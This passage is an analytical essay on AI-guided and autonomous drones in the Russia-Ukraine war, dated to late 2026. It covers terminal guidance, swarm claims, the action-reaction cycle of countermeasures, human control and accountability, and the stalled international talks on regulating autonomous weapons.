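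She was nonetheless sceptical about further progress. At the CSIS event, she said Ukrainian start-ups had built their military AI mostly from open-source technology and had reached a "glass ceiling", and that a breakthrough would require much more money and deeper research. The Institute for the Study of War took the same argument from her remarks, so it isn't independent support, but the institute also reported shortages of computing power and AI specialists. In 2024, Ukraine began buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones it made that year.

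### Terminal guidance spreads

A year later, Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argued that AI had largely solved the jamming problem for Ukraine's attack drones. By his account, terminal guidance spread widely to short-range FPV drones in 2025. Medium-range fixed-wing drones followed, and from the spring of 2026 they were relentlessly hitting Russian supply convoys. These medium-range drones operate up to about 150 miles from the contested strip between the armies, and Axe thinks they could prove decisive.

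Major Maksym Gromov said that his unit had launched 608 Lupynis drones in five months and that 436 of them, about 72%, had hit their targets (Smith, 2026, *Ukraine's autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale*). Of those hits, 284 were on moving vehicles or people, which addresses one of the complaints from 2025. The unit could also cover an area 10 kilometres deep, up from three.

Operators had told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeeded only 10 to 15% of the time, or 30 to 50% with highly skilled pilots. Her sources put the rate with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80%, which is consistent with Gromov's result. The software helps average pilots most, and Bondar found that soldiers could learn to use it in less than a day.

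None of this was a controlled comparison. Gromov spoke at an event organised by The Fourth Law and its sister company, Odd Systems, and a unit may save its better drones for easier or more valuable targets. Bondar also noted that the systems she studied could hit a tank without destroying it, because they could miss its weak spot.

Two of the best-known AI drones come from Swift Beat, a US company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its Bumblebee is a small quadcopter. A New York Times report preserved by the AI Incident Database describes a Ukrainian attack on a suspected Russian drone team near the border village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had stopped two attempts with ordinary quadcopters, so a pilot called Lipa was to make the third with a Bumblebee. Schmidt's drones hit their targets more than 70% of the time when flying autonomously, according to DroneXL's (2026)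 summary of the newspaper's investigation.

Swift Beat's Hornet is a fixed-wing drone for targets further away. UNITED24 Media reported that an unnamed source cited by the German newspaper BILD put its range at up to 100 kilometres, its warhead at about five kilograms and its price below €5,000. FPRI's *Back from the Front* (2026), a podcast with the analyst Rob Lee, describes Hornets as strike weapons for army corps, which each command several brigades. Lee also told ChinaTalk that Ukraine had regained its advantage in drones, and discussed the effect of Hornets and Bumblebees on Russian logistics.

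This progress is consistent with Bondar's "glass ceiling". Azhnyuk told NPR that his drones use simple image-recognition tools, which he compared to calculators. Ukraine seems to have got more out of basic technology by refining it and producing more of it. The country has also attracted some of the investment that Bondar said a leap would require. Schmidt backs Swift Beat, and the US company Axon invested in The Fourth Law in February 2026.

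### Swarms

Swarmer is the main test of whether Ukraine has gone beyond guiding individual drones. The company says its technology has flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to Kryzhanivska, and that one swarm can include up to 690 drones. Neither figure measures how often large groups coordinate in combat. A mission could involve very few drones. Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months preparing groups of ten or more FPV drones for operational use, and Kupriienko said cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread.

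He also said that Swarmer's drones do not decide independently what to do. As an example, he described an operator who sends ten drones to an area to find and strike tanks or jammers. The operator chooses the area, sets the priorities and is responsible for checking that there are no civilians there. Once the swarm is flying, a human can no longer correct it as a pilot could correct a single drone.

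Under the US definition, this would still be an autonomous weapon. The operator would choose the type of target and the search area, but the drones would select the particular tank and attack it without further approval. Kupriienko's description of human responsibility may be fair, but a human would not be in the loop for each attack.

### Claims of full autonomy

*The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, claims that Hornet drones attacked Russian supply routes "without human intervention". It describes the drones as programmed to lock on to targets and strike precisely. Terminal guidance can do this after a person has chosen the target, so the column does not establish that the Hornets chose their own.

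Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, made a stronger claim. He described a test in which drones had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in August. Such drones would meet the US definition. Ukraine has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field such weapons. Even if Kokhanovskyy is right, one test would not show that Ukrainian units routinely use drones this way.

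Some of the most specific claims are about Russia. The Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian expert's description of a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six, recognised and selected targets, and needed no operator to authorise the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in tests. This was probably the V2U, which Bendett discussed with Jacobsen, since the reports describe similar electronics. Bendett said the V2U reportedly would not work without chips from the US company Nvidia. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the drone, and he cautioned that most information about it comes from Ukrainian sources.

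A Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that an analysis of the wreckage found the drone had used AI to choose the target itself. Wreckage can show what software a drone carried, but it is harder to tell from it whether an operator also picked the target, so the analysis is better evidence of what the drone could do than of how the attack happened.

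LB.ua also reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say the Bumblebee can recognise a target from a database, lock on and strike it, with or without a pilot. If it does this without a pilot, and nobody approves the target beforehand, it too is an autonomous weapon. The soldiers do not say how often they use it that way.

### Bendett's judgements in late 2026

Bendett's view that people control most drones still looks right. In March 2026, Gromov said that terminal guidance on even half of the drones Ukraine bought would transform the battlefield, which implies that far fewer had it. NPR reported in October that dozens of units were using the Lupynis. If 50 units each launched them at the rate Gromov's did, they would use about 6,000 a month, less than 1% of the roughly 830,000 drones that Zelensky says Ukraine makes each month. Other companies' AI drones would raise the share,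 but they would have to be far more common than the Lupynis to make up a majority.

Bendett was also right to be careful with the word "swarm". The forecast he and Kirichenko made for 2025 was too optimistic, but Swarmer's own account in 2026 supports the more cautious position Bendett took later.

Two of Bendett's other judgements now need revising. He may have been right that AI was used mostly for data analysis in 2023, but by 2026 it was also steering weapons into their targets, including supply vehicles far behind the front. His description of "limited, small-scale" use in December 2025 fits poorly with Axe's chronology, in which AI guidance spread widely on FPV drones that year.

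His concern about small, fast changes is only partly out of date. Gromov's hits on moving targets are good evidence that software can follow a vehicle as it turns or speeds up, but they provide little evidence about whether it can recognise that the vehicle is a decoy or that the people beside it have surrendered.

The CNAS notice for Bendett's August 2026 appearance on the Drone Wars Podcast contains no new assessment of autonomy, so it does not show whether he would now make these changes. The December interview remains the better source for his position.

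## What the action-reaction cycle means

Terminal guidance is one response to jamming, and much of Bendett's account of the war describes a series of such responses. On the podcast for the Center for the National Interest, he said that whenever one side gains a technological advantage, the other soon copies or counters it. The advantage lasts between three weeks and three months, and then developers have to change the technology again. The term "action-reaction cycle" describes this pattern, though Bendett himself talks about "mirror imaging" and, at the CSIS event, about each development giving a push to "counter development".

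Interceptor drones show both kinds of reaction. Russian reconnaissance drones had become very good at watching the battlefield, so Ukraine built interceptors to bring them down. Russia then started developing its own interceptors against Ukraine's heavy bombers.

Bendett did not explain how he arrived at three weeks to three months, and some of his own examples lasted longer. *Evolution Not Revolution*, a CNAS report from February 2024 (Pettyjohn, 2024), already covered drone boats. In May 2025, Bendett said that Russians still admitted Ukraine had the advantage at sea and that their own models were only close to mass production. Ukraine's lead had therefore lasted at least 15 months. Pettyjohn offers a reason for the difference. Innovations that use commercial parts reach the enemy quickly because anyone can buy those parts. Ukraine could not, however, fully match Russia's specialised military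 drones. Bendett's range probably best fits cheap drones made from commercial parts.

### From radio to cable

Early in the war, one Ukrainian pilot could launch a drone from almost anywhere, Bendett and Kirichenko write in their essay for the Lieber Institute. Launching one later took extensive planning because Russia had developed countermeasures, the most effective of which was jamming. At first, both sides responded mainly by buying more drones, since protecting each one against jamming would have made it notably more expensive, according to Pettyjohn. Some drones also used a jammer's signal to home in on the jammer, Allen said at the CSIS event.

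The next countermeasure was the fibre-optic drone, which Russia used in large numbers from August 2024 against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region. Bendett says these drones disrupted Ukrainian supply lines and were largely responsible for pushing Ukraine out of most of the territory it had taken there.

Ukraine began copying the idea within about six months. Bendett and Kirichenko wrote in February 2025 that both sides had begun to put fibre-optic cable on their drones. In December, Bendett told Jacobsen that fibre-optic drones were striking far into the rear. Developers had also adapted the technology for ground robots, and many of Russia's small robots were switching from radio to cable.

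Physical defences have had to replace jamming. Ukraine puts up nets to catch drones that approach important supply roads, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, a June 2026 article by Michael Horowitz, Erin Dumbacher and Lauren Kahn. Its troops increasingly move supplies at night, in bad weather or under trees, when they are hardest for Russian drones to spot. These measures take more work than jamming. One jammer can stop every drone on the frequencies it covers, while a net protects only the stretch of road behind it.

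### The pressure to remove the operator

A cable protects the link between drone and pilot but leaves the pilot exposed. FPV operators have to stay near the area where they fly, and Pettyjohn describes how both armies use tracking software to find them. Bendett and Kirichenko write that Russian forces captured and executed nine Ukrainian drone operators in the Kursk region in October 2024. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 commentary, describes heavy Ukrainian losses to Rubicon and mentions a brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week.

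In their essay for the Modern War Institute, Bendett and Kirichenko wrote that both armies prioritize reducing the operator's involvement because trained pilots are hard to replace. Bendett later gave Jacobsen the same reason.

Guidance software protects drones from jamming better than it protects their pilots. Once a drone has locked on to its target, it has no link left to jam, but its pilot may still be close to the front. Long-distance remote control protects the pilot without letting the drone make any decisions. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country in the near term, and his ultimate goal is full autonomy.

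Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Its front-line units are at 50 to 60% of full strength, according to The Cipher Brief. Cables and remote control don't help much with this, because each drone still needs a pilot. The shortage is therefore a stronger reason for full autonomy than jamming is.

Bendett sees a similar possibility in Russia. He told Jacobsen that Russia would continue its infantry assaults as long as it had enough soldiers, and would probably turn to more advanced technology if it ran short. He wouldn't guess what that might look like, because nobody before 2022 had expected a war like this one.

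### Stalemate, imitation and procurement

At the CSIS event, Bendett connected the cycle to the stalemate, saying that both armies have the same drones, so neither can make much progress. Bendett and Kirichenko quote a similar argument from Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who was Ukraine's commander-in-chief in November 2023. Zaluzhnyi compared the situation to the First World War and thought only a large technological leap would break the deadlock.

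The commercial parts that let Russia and Ukraine copy each other are available to everyone else too. Bendett says any group with persistence, some money and access to Chinese supplies can assemble its own drones, and that YouTube has videos showing how. He sees drones like those used in Ukraine in conflicts across the Middle East, Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. By December 2025 he was also warning about criminal organisations and fibre-optic drones.

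The number of drones is much harder to copy, and Bendett thinks it is what makes this war unusual. A small armed group could use a few dozen FPV drones to ambush convoys, but it could not keep a whole front under constant watch.

The cycle also affects how armies should buy weapons. If an advantage lasts three months at most, an army that takes years to buy a drone may receive it long after the enemy has learned to defeat it. Bendett told Jacobsen that Western governments should cut bureaucracy, let soldiers influence requirements and give smaller companies more chances to compete. He thought Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department, had expressed the idea well in a memo on "drone dominance".

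Bendett's historical example is the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter that went from blueprint to flying prototypes in about five months. This shows that designers can work quickly in a war for survival, but much work remains between a prototype and mass production. He acknowledges that the United States is under much less pressure than Ukraine.

Some people in the US military object that a war with China would look different. Bendett replies that wars rarely unfold as expected, and cites Afghanistan, where the Taliban outlasted a far stronger opponent. This is a good argument for being able to change designs quickly, but a weaker one for buying the particular drones that work in Ukraine, which may be useless over the distances of the Pacific.

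### Human control and responsibility

In his 2023 essay, Bendett called a human-centred approach, in which operators make the final decisions, "essential" to the West's ethical use of AI. He also wanted the United States and its allies to agree on how they would use the technology.

By early 2025, however, Bendett and Kirichenko were writing that Ukraine's focus on survival often outweighed ethical concerns about autonomous weapons. They quoted a Ukrainian pilot who feared that Russia would get ahead in autonomous drones and would not care how many innocent people it killed. Bendett and Kirichenko still considered human involvement in targeting "key". So did the commander they interviewed from Ukraine's 128th Separate Mountain Assault Brigade, who wanted AI targeting limited to guiding munitions to coordinates that people had already programmed. The commander was happier to use AI for surveillance,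 where it might do better than a tired or inexperienced person.

Bendett and Kirichenko also warned that this innovation often harms civilians. Russian drone pilots hunt civilians in Kherson, and residents suspect that the pilots do this for training. The essay suggests that Russia may be training AI models in the same way, but it gives no evidence.

The essay also discusses what happens when only one side follows the rules. Russian troops have already attacked in civilian cars. If Ukraine trained its software to spare civilians, Russian soldiers could dress as civilians to avoid being targeted.

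When Jacobsen asked about ethics in December 2025, Bendett raised three problems. Software could pick the wrong target where civilians and combatants are hard to tell apart. An enemy could hack a system and turn it against its operators. And if a system chooses the wrong target by itself, somebody has to be responsible. Bendett called responsibility the central issue and did not offer a solution.

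Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that international law governs human decisions and so does not cover those made by weapons. The main example is a 2024 test, described by the drone developer Kokhanovskyy, in which ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. Kokhanovskyy said everything in the selected area was expected to die. But a person selected that area and launched the drones, so there is someone to hold responsible for the attack. Responsibility is harder to assign when a drone hits something its launcher had no reason to expect.

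Keeping a human in the loop may not be enough either. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which is more than one a minute, day and night. Ukrainian officials say people still validate the targets, but how carefully they can check each one depends on how many people share the work. An exhausted analyst who approves everything would meet Bendett's 2023 standard, since a human makes the final decision, but would prevent few mistakes.

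### Why the rules lag behind

Ukraine has few rules of its own on military AI. Bondar described its main document as a white paper with no legal force, which says the government does not aim to limit military AI. Kirichenko quotes her in *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, an AI Frontiers article he wrote without Bendett.

Bendett and Kirichenko thought a complete international ban was improbable. Governments expect autonomous drones to give them an advantage, and it is hard to restrict weapons that run on cheap commercial computers such as the Raspberry Pi. Some Russian experts, worried that military AI could get out of control, called for global regulation "in the interests of all humanity", but they too noted how difficult a ban would be while the outcomes of wars were at stake.

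Events have so far supported this pessimism. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, met in Geneva. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. The talks will continue until 2028, Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

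Bendett and Kirichenko's second-best solution was for each state to limit itself, guided by international norms as they develop. They argued that democracies' need for public trust gives them a reason to do this. Their own example of soldiers disguised as civilians shows the difficulty with such limits, which bind only the states that adopt them. A country fighting for its survival has the strongest reason to drop them.

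### Whether the advantages cancel out

Pettyjohn's report gives some support to the idea that the cycle keeps innovation from helping either side. Pettyjohn found that drones had not given either army a decisive edge, partly because of a fast "two-sided cycle of innovation and emulation". For example, Ukraine pioneered attacks with FPV drones, but Russia copied them in time to use against Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. Bendett reviewed the report before publication, so it is not fully independent support for his view.

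Two years later, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn reached a different conclusion in a Council on Foreign Relations article, arguing that innovation reversed the Russian gains of 2025. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, which they attribute largely to the growth of its drone operations, and it continued to advance that spring. Its drones were hitting targets 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, and some roads that Russia had used since 2022 became unusable.

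They also describe how one success can lead to another. Ukrainian drones attack Russian radar and jamming sites, which lets later drones fly deeper into Russian-held territory. Russia can copy the drones, but that won't restore the radars or reopen the roads. The advantage also came from using many precise drones together, which is probably harder to copy than a new device.

The territorial gain was modest, at seventy-eight square miles, or about nine miles by nine. According to the article, Russia was still attacking in the east and the front remained fluid. A gain over five days also can't show how much drones contributed. The article is better evidence that Ukraine regained momentum than that it found a lasting advantage.

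Bendett's account of Kursk also suggests that advantages do not simply cancel out. If fibre-optic drones did help push Ukraine out, Russia turned a temporary lead into territory that Ukraine did not regain by building the same drones. The cycle limits how long an invention gives an army an advantage. How much the army gains depends on what it does in that time and whether it has another invention ready.

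### Whether the cycle must end in full autonomy

The cycle could also seem to lead inevitably to drones that choose their own targets, and two warnings from September 2026 point that way. Zelensky told the United Nations that there could be a real likelihood of AI, not only people, making battlefield decisions as early as 2027, and that peace was needed before then, according to Korrespondent.net's *Зеленский в ООН*. McAuliffe (2026), a weapons technology expert, writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. McAuliffe worries that armies will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and the protection of civilians.

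Neither Zelensky nor McAuliffe says that this must happen. Zelensky was arguing for peace, so he had a reason to stress the danger. McAuliffe's forecast could also come true with people controlling most drones, since even 5,000 autonomous drones would be a tiny share of what Ukraine makes in a month.

So far, developers have often found easier ways around jamming than AI, such as controlling drones by cable. Bendett and Kirichenko write that newer models of Russia's long-range Shahed drones use another workaround, carrying 4G modems with Ukrainian SIM cards so they can navigate by Ukraine's mobile phone masts. Terminal guidance also gives an army much of the benefit of autonomy while leaving the choice of target to a person.

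These alternatives have limits. Many of the targets that Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn describe are beyond the reach of a cable. Human approval can also be too slow. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could get people killed. Full autonomy is likely to spread first in this kind of air defence, where the targets have no crew and a mistake is less likely to kill someone.

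Attacks on people and vehicles are harder to automate, partly because the enemy will react to the automation too. In October 2026, Maksym Savanevskyi discussed in LB.ua why jamming may lose its effect on AI-guided drones and what decoys can achieve against them. An operator choosing a target may notice that a tank is made of plywood, but a drone choosing its own target has only its software to rely on. Each improvement in autonomy therefore gives the other side more reason to invest in decoys.
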